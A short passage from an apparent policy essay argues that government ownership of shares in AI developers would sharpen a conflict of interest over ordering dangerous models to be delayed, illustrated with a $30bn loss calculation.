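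The conflict of interest could get worse if the government owned shares in AI developers. The Atomic Energy Commission had conflicts of interest, but it never owned shares. In June Trump showed interest in taking public stakes in leading AI companies, according to The Cairo Review, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. If the government owned 10 per cent of a developer worth $1.5tn, and ordering the company to delay a dangerous model cut its value by a fifth, the government would lose $30bn.
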